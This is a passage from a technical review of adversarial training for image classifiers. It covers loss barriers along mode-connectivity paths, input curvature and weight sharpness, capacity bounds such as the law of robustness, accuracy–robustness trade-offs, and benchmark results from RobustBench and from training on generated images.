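None of the paths had a barrier in natural loss. On the path from the natural to the adversarially trained network, this loss rose gradually towards the adversarially trained end, where both training and test error were higher. Robust loss, however, had a barrier on all three paths. Between the two adversarially trained networks, the intermediate networks were less robust than either end, although their natural losses were similar. The result for the path between the natural and adversarially trained networks also held on CIFAR-100.

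Zhao and colleagues take the barrier between the natural and the robust network as geometric evidence that robustness involves a trade-off. But the barrier also appears between two networks trained in the same way, so it can't show that the natural and robust networks differ in kind. A simpler reading is that natural loss hardly distinguishes robust networks from fragile ones, so a path trained only to keep natural loss low can leave the robust region.

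They therefore also trained the paths adversarially, by attacking each randomly drawn network before updating $c$. The barrier in robust loss then disappeared between two robust networks and between two natural ones, but remained between a natural and a robust network. Part of this remaining barrier is unavoidable, because the natural network itself has a high robust loss, so no path from it can have a low robust loss throughout.

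Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, later found a similar contrast using two networks, one trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 and the other against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 1. A path connecting the two and trained on natural loss had low robust accuracy against both attacks. When they trained the path against both kinds of perturbation, networks all along it resisted both, so robust solutions for different norms are not necessarily isolated from one another.

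#### The arbitrary order of neurons

A barrier can also arise merely from the order of the hidden neurons. Reordering a robust network's hidden neurons moves it to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes, but a path between the original and the reordered copy may well cross a barrier.

Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, corrected for this before training a path. For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activity of every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, then reordered the second network's neurons so that matched pairs correlated as strongly as possible. This takes little compute, and it helped even for naturally trained networks. With a small ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, the networks at the ends of the path had an accuracy of 89.0%, and the worst network along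 it had 82.8% without alignment and 87.8% with it.

Tatro and colleagues then joined pairs of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100, with paths that they also trained adversarially. Without alignment, the paths had barriers in both clean and robust accuracy. Alignment removed or greatly reduced the barrier in clean accuracy and considerably lowered the one in robust accuracy. With a ResNet32, the network at the middle of the aligned path was better than those at the ends, by 5.3 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.3 in robust accuracy. They conclude that most of the barrier between robust networks comes from the order of the neurons.

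This does not quite agree with Zhao and colleagues, who found no barrier between two robust networks on an adversarially trained path, even without alignment. But Liu and colleagues also found that two adversarially trained networks were less well connected in adversarial loss than natural networks are in natural loss. Differences in architecture may partly explain the disagreement. When Tatro and colleagues tested naturally trained networks, alignment mattered most for small ones, so wide networks may have enough alternative paths without it. Tatro and colleagues did not align a natural network with a robust one, so neuron order may also account for some of the barrier between those two.

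#### Paths and the natural solution set

If every network along a path labels all the training images correctly, the whole path lies in the natural solution set. Low natural loss is weaker evidence, because the average can be low even when some images are misclassified. In the mixed pair of Zhao and colleagues, the adversarially trained network misclassified some training images, so the path must leave the set before reaching that network, even though the natural loss along the path has no barrier.

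The low-loss path shows that no region of high natural loss separates the robust network from natural solutions. It does not show where natural training would go. Natural loss is about the same everywhere on the path, so minimizing it does not favor moving toward the robust network. Constructing the path also requires already having the robust network, and it took adversarial training to find it.

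A barrier is specific to the curve it was measured along, and another curve with more bends, or another order of the neurons, might avoid it. Robust fits are also natural fits, so two networks separated by a barrier in robust loss can both be in the natural solution set.

### Curvature around the images

Reordering a network's neurons does not change the shape of its loss around an image, as a function of the pixels. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training changes this shape. They trained a ResNet-18 naturally, then continued training it on adversarial examples for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Comparing the same network before and after isolates the effect of the adversarial examples but does not show how two networks trained from scratch would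 differ.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input values. A large eigenvalue means the slope of the loss changes quickly in some direction. Because ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, the exact second derivatives can be misleading. They therefore compared the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away, which captures the bend between pieces.

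On both datasets, the average curvature over 100 test images fell sharply after the adversarial epochs. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also looked flatter, and the boundary was further from the image.

A short calculation shows why curvature should matter. Suppose that the loss at an image has to rise by $c$ before the label changes, that its gradient has length $g$, and that the largest eigenvalue is $\nu$. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a perturbation of length $\alpha$ can raise it by at most $g\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives a lower bound on the length of any successful perturbation:

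$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $g = c = 1$, the bound is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.2 when $\nu = 40$. It is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between those two directions rose from 0.43 before the adversarial epochs to 0.90 after them.

Low curvature also makes attacks simpler, because one gradient is then enough to estimate the loss over the whole ball. Against perturbations of 4/255, the natural network was 38.0% accurate under a one-step attack but only 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. After the adversarial epochs, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the 20-step attack was only slightly more effective than the one-step attack.

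#### Does low curvature cause the robustness?

Adversarial training might flatten the loss only as a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks on clean images with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, without minimising the adversarial loss. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD attacks of size 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, attacked |
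|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty gave most of the robustness of adversarial training, so reduced curvature probably contributes to robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, also treats flatness as a general property of robust networks. It gives the example of randomised smoothing, a defence that also reduces curvature by averaging a classifier's decisions over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

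Flatness alone cannot make a model robust, though. A linear model's output has no curvature, yet in Khoury's learning problem the adaptive solution was linear and very fragile. Robustness also depends on the size of the gradient, as the bound shows. The penalised networks lost more than 11 points of clean test accuracy, about as much as adversarially trained networks lose. Their robustness is not evidence that natural training could have found a robust network unaided, because the penalty changes the objective.

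Zhao and colleagues found the same link along their paths. Where robust loss was high, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was high too, while natural loss stayed nearly constant. Their proof of the connection is less convincing than the measurement, because it assumes that natural loss is constant along the path and then differentiates that loss with respect to the input. This step is valid only if the loss at every nearby input is also constant along the path, in which case the curvature could not vary along the path either.

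### Sharpness around the weights

Researchers call a minimum sharp if a small change in the weights, with the images held fixed, raises the loss steeply. The Hessian for this case contains the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues need not behave like those of the input Hessian.

Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii up to 8/255, and for small convolutional networks on MNIST at radii up to 0.4. The eigenvalues grew with the radius in both cases. Training at a larger radius therefore finds a sharper minimum in weight space, even though it flattens the loss around the images.

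In their account, this happens because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and can change abruptly. Their smallest example has one input, $x = 1$, one weight $w$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{wx})$, which is low when $w$ is negative. The adversary may move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst input is $1 + \varepsilon$ for positive $w$ and $1 - \varepsilon$ for negative $w$. The slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps at $w = 0$, from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the left to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the right.

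At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the slope changes from 0.2 to 0.8, and training can still lower the loss by making $w$ more negative. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it changes from $-0.1$ to 1.1, so the minimum is now at the kink, where $w = 0$. The model then gives the same output for every input, much like the small networks that collapsed on MNIST.

Liu and colleagues checked this account in large networks by moving the weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the resulting adversarial perturbations. Along a random direction, the perturbations stayed similar and robust error did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, they differed much more and robust error rose sharply. The gradients at the end of training were also larger when the perturbation radius was larger, whereas in natural training they were almost zero. An adversarially trained network may therefore still be moving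 around near a minimum when training stops, which makes its solution less definite than that of a naturally trained network.

Liu and colleagues computed each network's sharpness on the loss it was trained on, with its own radius, so these measurements do not compare natural and adversarially trained networks as solutions to the same problem. A network can be a sharp minimum of the adversarial loss and a flat minimum of the natural loss. Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the eigenvalues without changing any predictions.

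## When no natural solution is robust

Any classifier that fits the training data robustly also fits them naturally, but sometimes no robust fit exists. Examples of different classes may lie too close together, some labels may be wrong, or the network may be too small. The robust objective may then favour a model that has a worse natural fit. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict on new data, even when the training set allows a robust fit.

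### Overlapping perturbation balls

If two training examples with different labels are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them share an input. No classifier can give that input both labels, so no robust fit exists.

The smallest case, from *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021), has one point at $-1$ with label 0 and one at $1$ with label 1. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the $\varepsilon$-balls around the two points overlap, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one point.

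A natural solution can still make the fewest possible robust errors when the balls overlap. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, a classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at $0.75$ labels both points correctly and makes one robust error, which is the minimum. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2, each ball contains the other point, so every natural solution makes two robust errors, while a classifier that always outputs 0 makes one.

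A smooth loss can make the robust solution differ from the natural solutions at a smaller $\varepsilon$. The linear model $wx + b$ that minimises the robust logistic loss on these two points has $w = b = 0$ as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tests whether overlap occurs in practice by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The last column below is half the smallest distance, which is the radius at which balls around two images of different classes first touch.

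| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Radius at which balls touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The balls do not overlap at the usual radii or at the larger radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. One SVHN image appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can fit every example in the raw dataset, even without an adversary.

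A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is therefore a robust fit on all four cleaned datasets. An image moved by less than half the distance between classes stays closer to its starting point than to any image of another class. So overlap cannot explain why some networks, such as the VGG network of Zhao and colleagues, still misclassify some clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training.

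### Robust fitting needs more capacity

The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set, which a network with a limited number of weights may be unable to do. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compared the capacity needed for natural and robust fitting. It measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way.

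For natural training, a four-layer network with a number of parameters proportional to $n$ can fit any labels on any $n$ inputs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and its VC dimension is at most of order $n\log n$. If a class of models must also be able to give the right label throughout the ball around each input, its VC dimension must be at least of order $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

The factor $d$ comes from a geometric argument. If $d+1$ points lie very close together, with no more of them on any flat surface than necessary, a flat boundary can separate the positive points from the negative ones however they are labeled. Because the points are so close, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ on one side of the boundary can cover all the positive points, and another on the other side can cover all the negative ones. Each group needs two balls, so a class that can label any $n$ separate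 balls freely can also label $n/2$ such groups freely, or about $nd/2$ points.

The result concerns the hardest arrangement of inputs and labels, so a particular dataset may need much less capacity. In Khoury's learning problem, for instance, a single nonzero weight gives a robust fit.

#### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a result that applies to typical random data. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in a model's output to the change in input that causes it. If a model outputs $1$ or $-1$ on an example, the output's sign cannot change within a distance of $1/L$ of that example, so a small $L$ guarantees robustness.

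Their theorem concerns models with $p$ parameters and data with noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the label given the input, which is the squared error of the best possible predictor. If a model's training error is below $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\tau$, then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Inputs have length about 1 in this formula. With only about $n$ parameters, which is enough for a natural fit, the Lipschitz constant must be of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it bounded as $d$ grows takes about $nd$ parameters. The bound holds for every model in the class, so a network that is too small has no smooth natural solution for any optimiser to find.

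The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. On such data, a smooth function stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore takes at least one of the values $1$ and $-1$ with probability below roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random, the chance that the function fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like roughly $e^p$ separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

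About $nd$ parameters are also sufficient, because one can place a smooth bump of height $y_i$ at each training input $x_i$ and add the bumps up. Storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Counting every pixel as a dimension gives $nd \approx 47$ million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, and using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers $nd$ to roughly 1 to 9 million. In the experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

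They call this comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and $\ell_2$ smoothness, while the experiments measured test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The law also bounds the steepest slope anywhere, but a classifier only has to be smooth near the data. Robustness within a small radius also takes fewer parameters. At a tenth of the input's length, a Lipschitz constant of about 10 is enough, which divides the required number of parameters by 100.

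The factor $d$ depends on the distribution. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so a constant $L$ would need about $n$ parameters, no more than a natural fit. The paper also shows that no model of any size can fit some datasets smoothly. With far more examples than $e^d$, the inputs are so close together that every interpolating function must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound, under an extra condition on capacity, for some distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), others have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

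The law does not apply to a small model that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could produce such a model by ending training once the error reaches the noise level. That model can be smooth because it is outside the natural solution set.

#### Small networks in practice

Mądry and colleagues argue that small MNIST networks give every image the same label after adversarial training because they lack capacity. A network too small to represent a robust boundary must, in their account, lose natural accuracy to gain any robustness. On CIFAR-10, the average worst-case training loss of a standard ResNet ended at 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the correct class. A version with layers ten times as wide reached a loss of 0.02 and classified every perturbed training image correctly.

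Lack of capacity is hard to distinguish from a failure of the optimiser. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports that adversarial training of a small CIFAR-10 network collapsed at all three learning rates tried. A modified form of adversarial training did not collapse on the same architecture and gave better robust accuracy than natural training, with only a moderate loss of clean accuracy. The network was therefore large enough for a useful compromise that standard adversarial training did not reach. For small networks, Liu and colleagues recommend gradually increasing the perturbation radius.

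### Mislabelled examples

A model in the natural solution set reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". A classifier that fits this label is wrong on that image, so an adversary can change any new cat image within $\varepsilon$ of it into the mislabelled one, and the classifier will output "dog". Sanyal and colleagues studied this vulnerability of interpolating classifiers in 2021.

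A small share of wrong labels can make a much larger share of inputs vulnerable. Suppose the data form 1,000 equally common clusters, each narrower than $\varepsilon$ and containing a single class, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. An interpolating classifier is vulnerable throughout every cluster that contains a wrong label. About 10% of the clusters contain one with 10,000 training examples, 63% with 100,000, and practically all with a million. Clean accuracy need not fall, because the classifier can be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

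Ignoring the wrong labels lowers the robust error here. With 100,000 examples, any natural fit makes robust errors on about 64% of the training set, because one mislabelled example causes robust errors throughout its cluster. A classifier that gives each cluster its true label makes robust errors only on the 1% of examples with wrong labels. Minimising the robust error therefore leads towards a better classifier outside the natural solution set.

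This only happens when an adversary can reach the mislabelled examples from other examples. In the high-dimensional setting of Chen, Cao and Gu, the inputs are far apart, and a linear classifier can fit wrong labels with almost no harm. Standard image datasets also have well-separated inputs. Yang and colleagues found that no CIFAR-10 test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image with a different label, about seven times the usual attack radius, so an adversary cannot reach a wrongly labelled training image from any test image. Wrong labels could still do harm by distorting the boundary over a wider area, but the argument above doesn't show that they do.

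### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

The conflict so far has been on the training set, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al.) describes a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new data, however many examples it learns from.

Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $\pm1$ most of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each Gaussian with a small mean that has the same sign as the label. For example, the strong feature could be right 95% of the time, and there could be 10,000 weak features with variance 1 and mean 0.03 times the label.

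One weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the average of 10,000 predicts the class reliably, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a radius of 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to $-0.03$, which makes the average predict the wrong class just as reliably. The adversary can barely change the strong feature.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
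|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Every other classifier faces the same conflict. After the shift, the weak features of a positive example have exactly the distribution of a negative example's. The strong feature is $+1$ in 95% of the shifted positive examples but only 5% of the ordinary negative ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. Labeling an input with a strong feature of $+1$ positive therefore raises accuracy under attack by at most 19 times as much as it lowers clean accuracy. For a strong feature of $-1$ the ratio is smaller. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the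 strong feature reaches.

This conflict would not show up on the training set. Among 50,000 examples from this distribution, even the closest two with different labels would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Balls of radius 0.06 around the examples would be far from overlapping, so the nearest-neighbour classifier would fit the training set robustly, but it would do little better than guessing on new data.

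#### The reply from separated data

Yang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They prove that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius $r$. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the closest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the input's own class remains at least as close as any other.

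The Tsipras distribution does not meet this condition, because Gaussian features are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The impossibility result also holds only when the radius is at least twice the mean of the weak features. Yang and colleagues combine their theorem with the measured distances between image classes and conclude that existing training methods cause the trade-off.

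The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak support for its assumption. A sample of 50,000 from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same test by a wider margin than any of the four image datasets, although its classes overlap. When there are thousands of features, distances between sampled examples are little evidence of whether the classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. For images, human vision is probably better evidence. People hardly notice a perturbation of 8/255, so they are both accurate and robust at that radius.

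Their experiments show that poor fit to the training set is not the main problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of training images under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% under attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, dropout raised clean test accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust test accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it left robust accuracy almost unchanged and raised clean accuracy to 85.2%, still below the 93.8% reached by natural training.

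A robust and accurate classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from a limited sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers distributions on which some linear classifier is perfectly robust. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension, but the number needed for natural accuracy does not depend on it if the classes are far enough apart relative to their size.

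### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

If one allows any classifier at all, without regard to architecture or optimiser, the effect of the adversary has an exact geometric description. A classifier for two classes is then simply a region $A$ of the input space in which it answers 1. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of the two classes, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ the distributions of their inputs. Bungert and colleagues show that

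$$\text{robust error}(A) = \text{natural error}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{w_0}{\varepsilon}\,\rho_0\{x \notin A : \mathrm{dist}(x, A) < \varepsilon\} + \frac{w_1}{\varepsilon}\,\rho_1\{x \in A : \mathrm{dist}(x, A^c) < \varepsilon\},$$

where $A^c$ is everything outside $A$. The second term is the boundary error of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, which here measures the correctly labelled data in a strip along the boundary. Dividing it by the width $\varepsilon$ gives a kind of perimeter, weighted by how much data lies near the boundary.

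Adversarial training on the classification error is thus natural training plus a penalty on the length of the boundary. This penalty can move the boundary away from where natural training would put it.

#### A shrinking disc

Suppose the inputs spread evenly over a large flat area. Those inside a disc of radius $R$ belong to class 1 and those outside to class 0. The natural error is zero only if $A$ is that disc (apart from sets of area zero). Now let $A$ be a disc with the same centre and a radius $s$ within $\varepsilon$ of $R$. The robust errors are the class 0 inputs out to radius $s + \varepsilon$ and the class 1 inputs beyond radius $s - \varepsilon$. Together they fill a ring of area

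$$\pi(s+\varepsilon)^2 - \pi(s-\varepsilon)^2 = 4\pi s\varepsilon .$$

A smaller disc has a smaller ring, so shrinking $A$ helps until $s = R - \varepsilon$. At that point no perturbation can move a class 0 input into $A$, and shrinking it further only adds errors on class 1. The table gives the errors for $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as percentages of the area of the true disc.

| Radius of $A$ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
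|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 15% | 51% |

The best robust classifier mislabels 19% of class 1 without any attack, but this reduces the robust error from 40% to 36%. No other shape does better, because a disc has the smallest strip around it of any shape with the same area. If $R$ is less than $2\varepsilon$, the region is so small that the best robust classifier answers 0 everywhere. A lone mislabelled example in the middle of another class is an extreme case of such a small region.

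The boundary shifts here because it is curved. Moving a straight boundary between two equally dense classes has no benefit, since its length stays the same. The conflict also disappears if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the boundary can then run through the middle of the gap, where the strip around it contains no data.

#### Very small radii

Often many classifiers share the lowest possible natural error, for example because some regions contain no data. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the best robust classifiers converge as the radius shrinks to zero. Their limit has the smallest weighted perimeter among the classifiers with the lowest natural error. In this limit, adversarial training picks a robust solution from those that natural training could have found, as Khoury's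 question suggests. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) gives equations for how the best boundary moves as the radius grows from zero.

Bungert and colleagues' formula also holds for a finite training set. They prove that with Euclidean perturbations some minimiser of the robust error always has a smooth boundary, even if the best natural classifiers have irregular ones. The penalty describes which classifiers do well on the objective, but training may not produce one of them, because the network may be unable to represent that boundary and because training uses a smooth loss in place of the error count.

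### What interpolation costs in regression

In linear regression, the squared loss alone can cause adversarial training to give up a perfect fit to the training data. When labels are noisy, giving up that fit can also be necessary for good predictions under attack. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, by Peng and Yang, proves this for every method that interpolates, meaning that it fits the training data perfectly, whether or not the method is linear.

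The labels are $Y_i = f^*(X_i) + \xi_i$, where $f^*$ is an unknown smooth function and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The inputs spread fairly evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube. An adversary may move each new input by up to $\varepsilon$, and the risk is the expected squared distance between the attacked prediction and the true value $f^*(X)$. Peng and Yang study the minimax risk, which is the risk of the best possible method on the hardest function in the class. If $\beta$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$, the minimax risk over all methods is of order

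$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

A method that must fit every training label to within $\delta$ has an additional term,

$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,\|X_i - x\|\le\varepsilon} \left(|\xi_i| - \delta\right)_+^2 dx ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The term has a simple cause. An interpolating model reproduces the noise at each training input, so the adversary moves a new input to whichever training input within reach has the largest noise.

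For a perfect fit, the extra term is of order $n\varepsilon^d$ while $n\varepsilon^d$ is small. The term stops shrinking once a typical ball contains a training example, and eventually grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$. More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Without an adversary, perfect fitting does not worsen the best achievable rate. Under attack, a loose fit, with $\delta$ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, restores the best rate.

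Simulations with one input variable match this account. In one, the inputs covered an interval of length 4, the noise had variance 0.5 and the adversary had radius 0.1. When the number of examples rose from 80 to 300, the risk of a method that does not interpolate fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of an interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246. On average, this adversary can reach 4 training inputs out of 80, or 15 out of 300. The largest squared noise averages about 1.2 among 4 examples and about 2.2 among 15, so noise accounts for nearly all of the interpolating method's risk.

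Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can give an interpolating network the best possible robustness. Their theorem is less informative about images. With the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, $n\varepsilon^d$ is practically zero at the usual radius, and the training images are too far apart for their balls to overlap. The extra term would matter only if images varied in far fewer dimensions, and photographs do not spread evenly over a cube. Donhauser and colleagues found that a robust interpolating classifier can overfit even without noise, so the general point does not depend on noise.

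The effect is clear on a small real dataset. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the training error fell, the error on unperturbed test data rose from 0.595 to 0.681, and the error under attacks of radius 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest after 20 epochs, and the error on unperturbed data was lowest after 30, so the most robust network appeared long before training came close to fitting the data.

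## What adversarial training can and cannot defend against

If adversarial training only selects a robust solution that natural training could also have found, other methods that favour robust solutions, including ones that need less compute, might work as well. None of them could achieve robustness that the model class or the data rule out. The adversarial training objective covers only the training examples and one set of perturbations, so it does not guarantee protection on new images or against other attacks.

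If adversarial training instead leads to a different kind of solution, such as one that relies on the visual patterns people use, some of its robustness should carry over to new images and to perturbations absent from training. Experiments on image networks support parts of both accounts.

### Other ways of selecting a robust model

For linear classifiers, methods that need less computation than adversarial training can select a robust solution. Faghri and colleagues showed that a very small $\ell_1$ penalty or coordinate descent finds the classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin without using perturbed inputs. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as an alternative to adversarial training. One of their experiments used a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s while an attacker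 could change every pixel by a quarter of its full range. A single gradient step finds the worst such perturbation for a linear model, so a stronger attack could not raise the error rates in this experiment.

| Linear classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
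| $\ell_2$ penalty, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |

The $\ell_1$ penalty does best, as the theory of linear models predicts for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But its 43% error rate is still high for a task with two classes, where giving every image the same label would be wrong about half the time. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that one such figure is not very informative by itself. They still prefer the $\ell_2$ penalty, and warn that comparing defences at a single point favours those that overfit to one type of attack.

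RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences for deep networks with AutoAttack. AutoAttack has no settings to tune and combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The table gives RobustBench results on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
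| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |

Jacobian regularisation penalises large derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Manifold regularisation encourages similar outputs for inputs that are close together on the surface where the data lie. Neither method gives useful robustness here. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues comes within six points of early adversarial training, even under AutoAttack. The table compares networks with different architectures, so small differences in it mean little.

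Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network against worst-case changes to its weights, rather than its inputs, to find flat minima. RobustBench lists a network trained with both adversarial training and adversarial changes to the weights, but none trained with sharpness-aware minimisation alone. The listed network has a robust accuracy of 56.17%, compared with 53.08% for a network of the same architecture that Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained with their own variant of adversarial training. Favouring flat minima may therefore improve the choice among robust networks, but these figures do not show that it can replace adversarial training.

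### Robust overfitting

A network can resist attacks on most of its training images and still be easy to attack on new ones, as Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was. This gap can widen as training continues. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on the test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this pattern on several image datasets in 2020. They found that stopping training near the peak worked about as well as most previously proposed improvements to adversarial training. Their network has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench.

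Adversarial training can produce a network that is robust around the training images but fragile elsewhere, because it selects networks only by their behavior around those images. Many networks are robust around the same 50,000 images but behave differently elsewhere, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. Training on more images would rule out some of the fragile ones.

#### Generated images

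Researchers now add millions of artificial images to the training data, usually from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training the same vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real images and 50 million generated ones. Every run lasted 1,000 epochs, and the attack was PGD with 40 steps.

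| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
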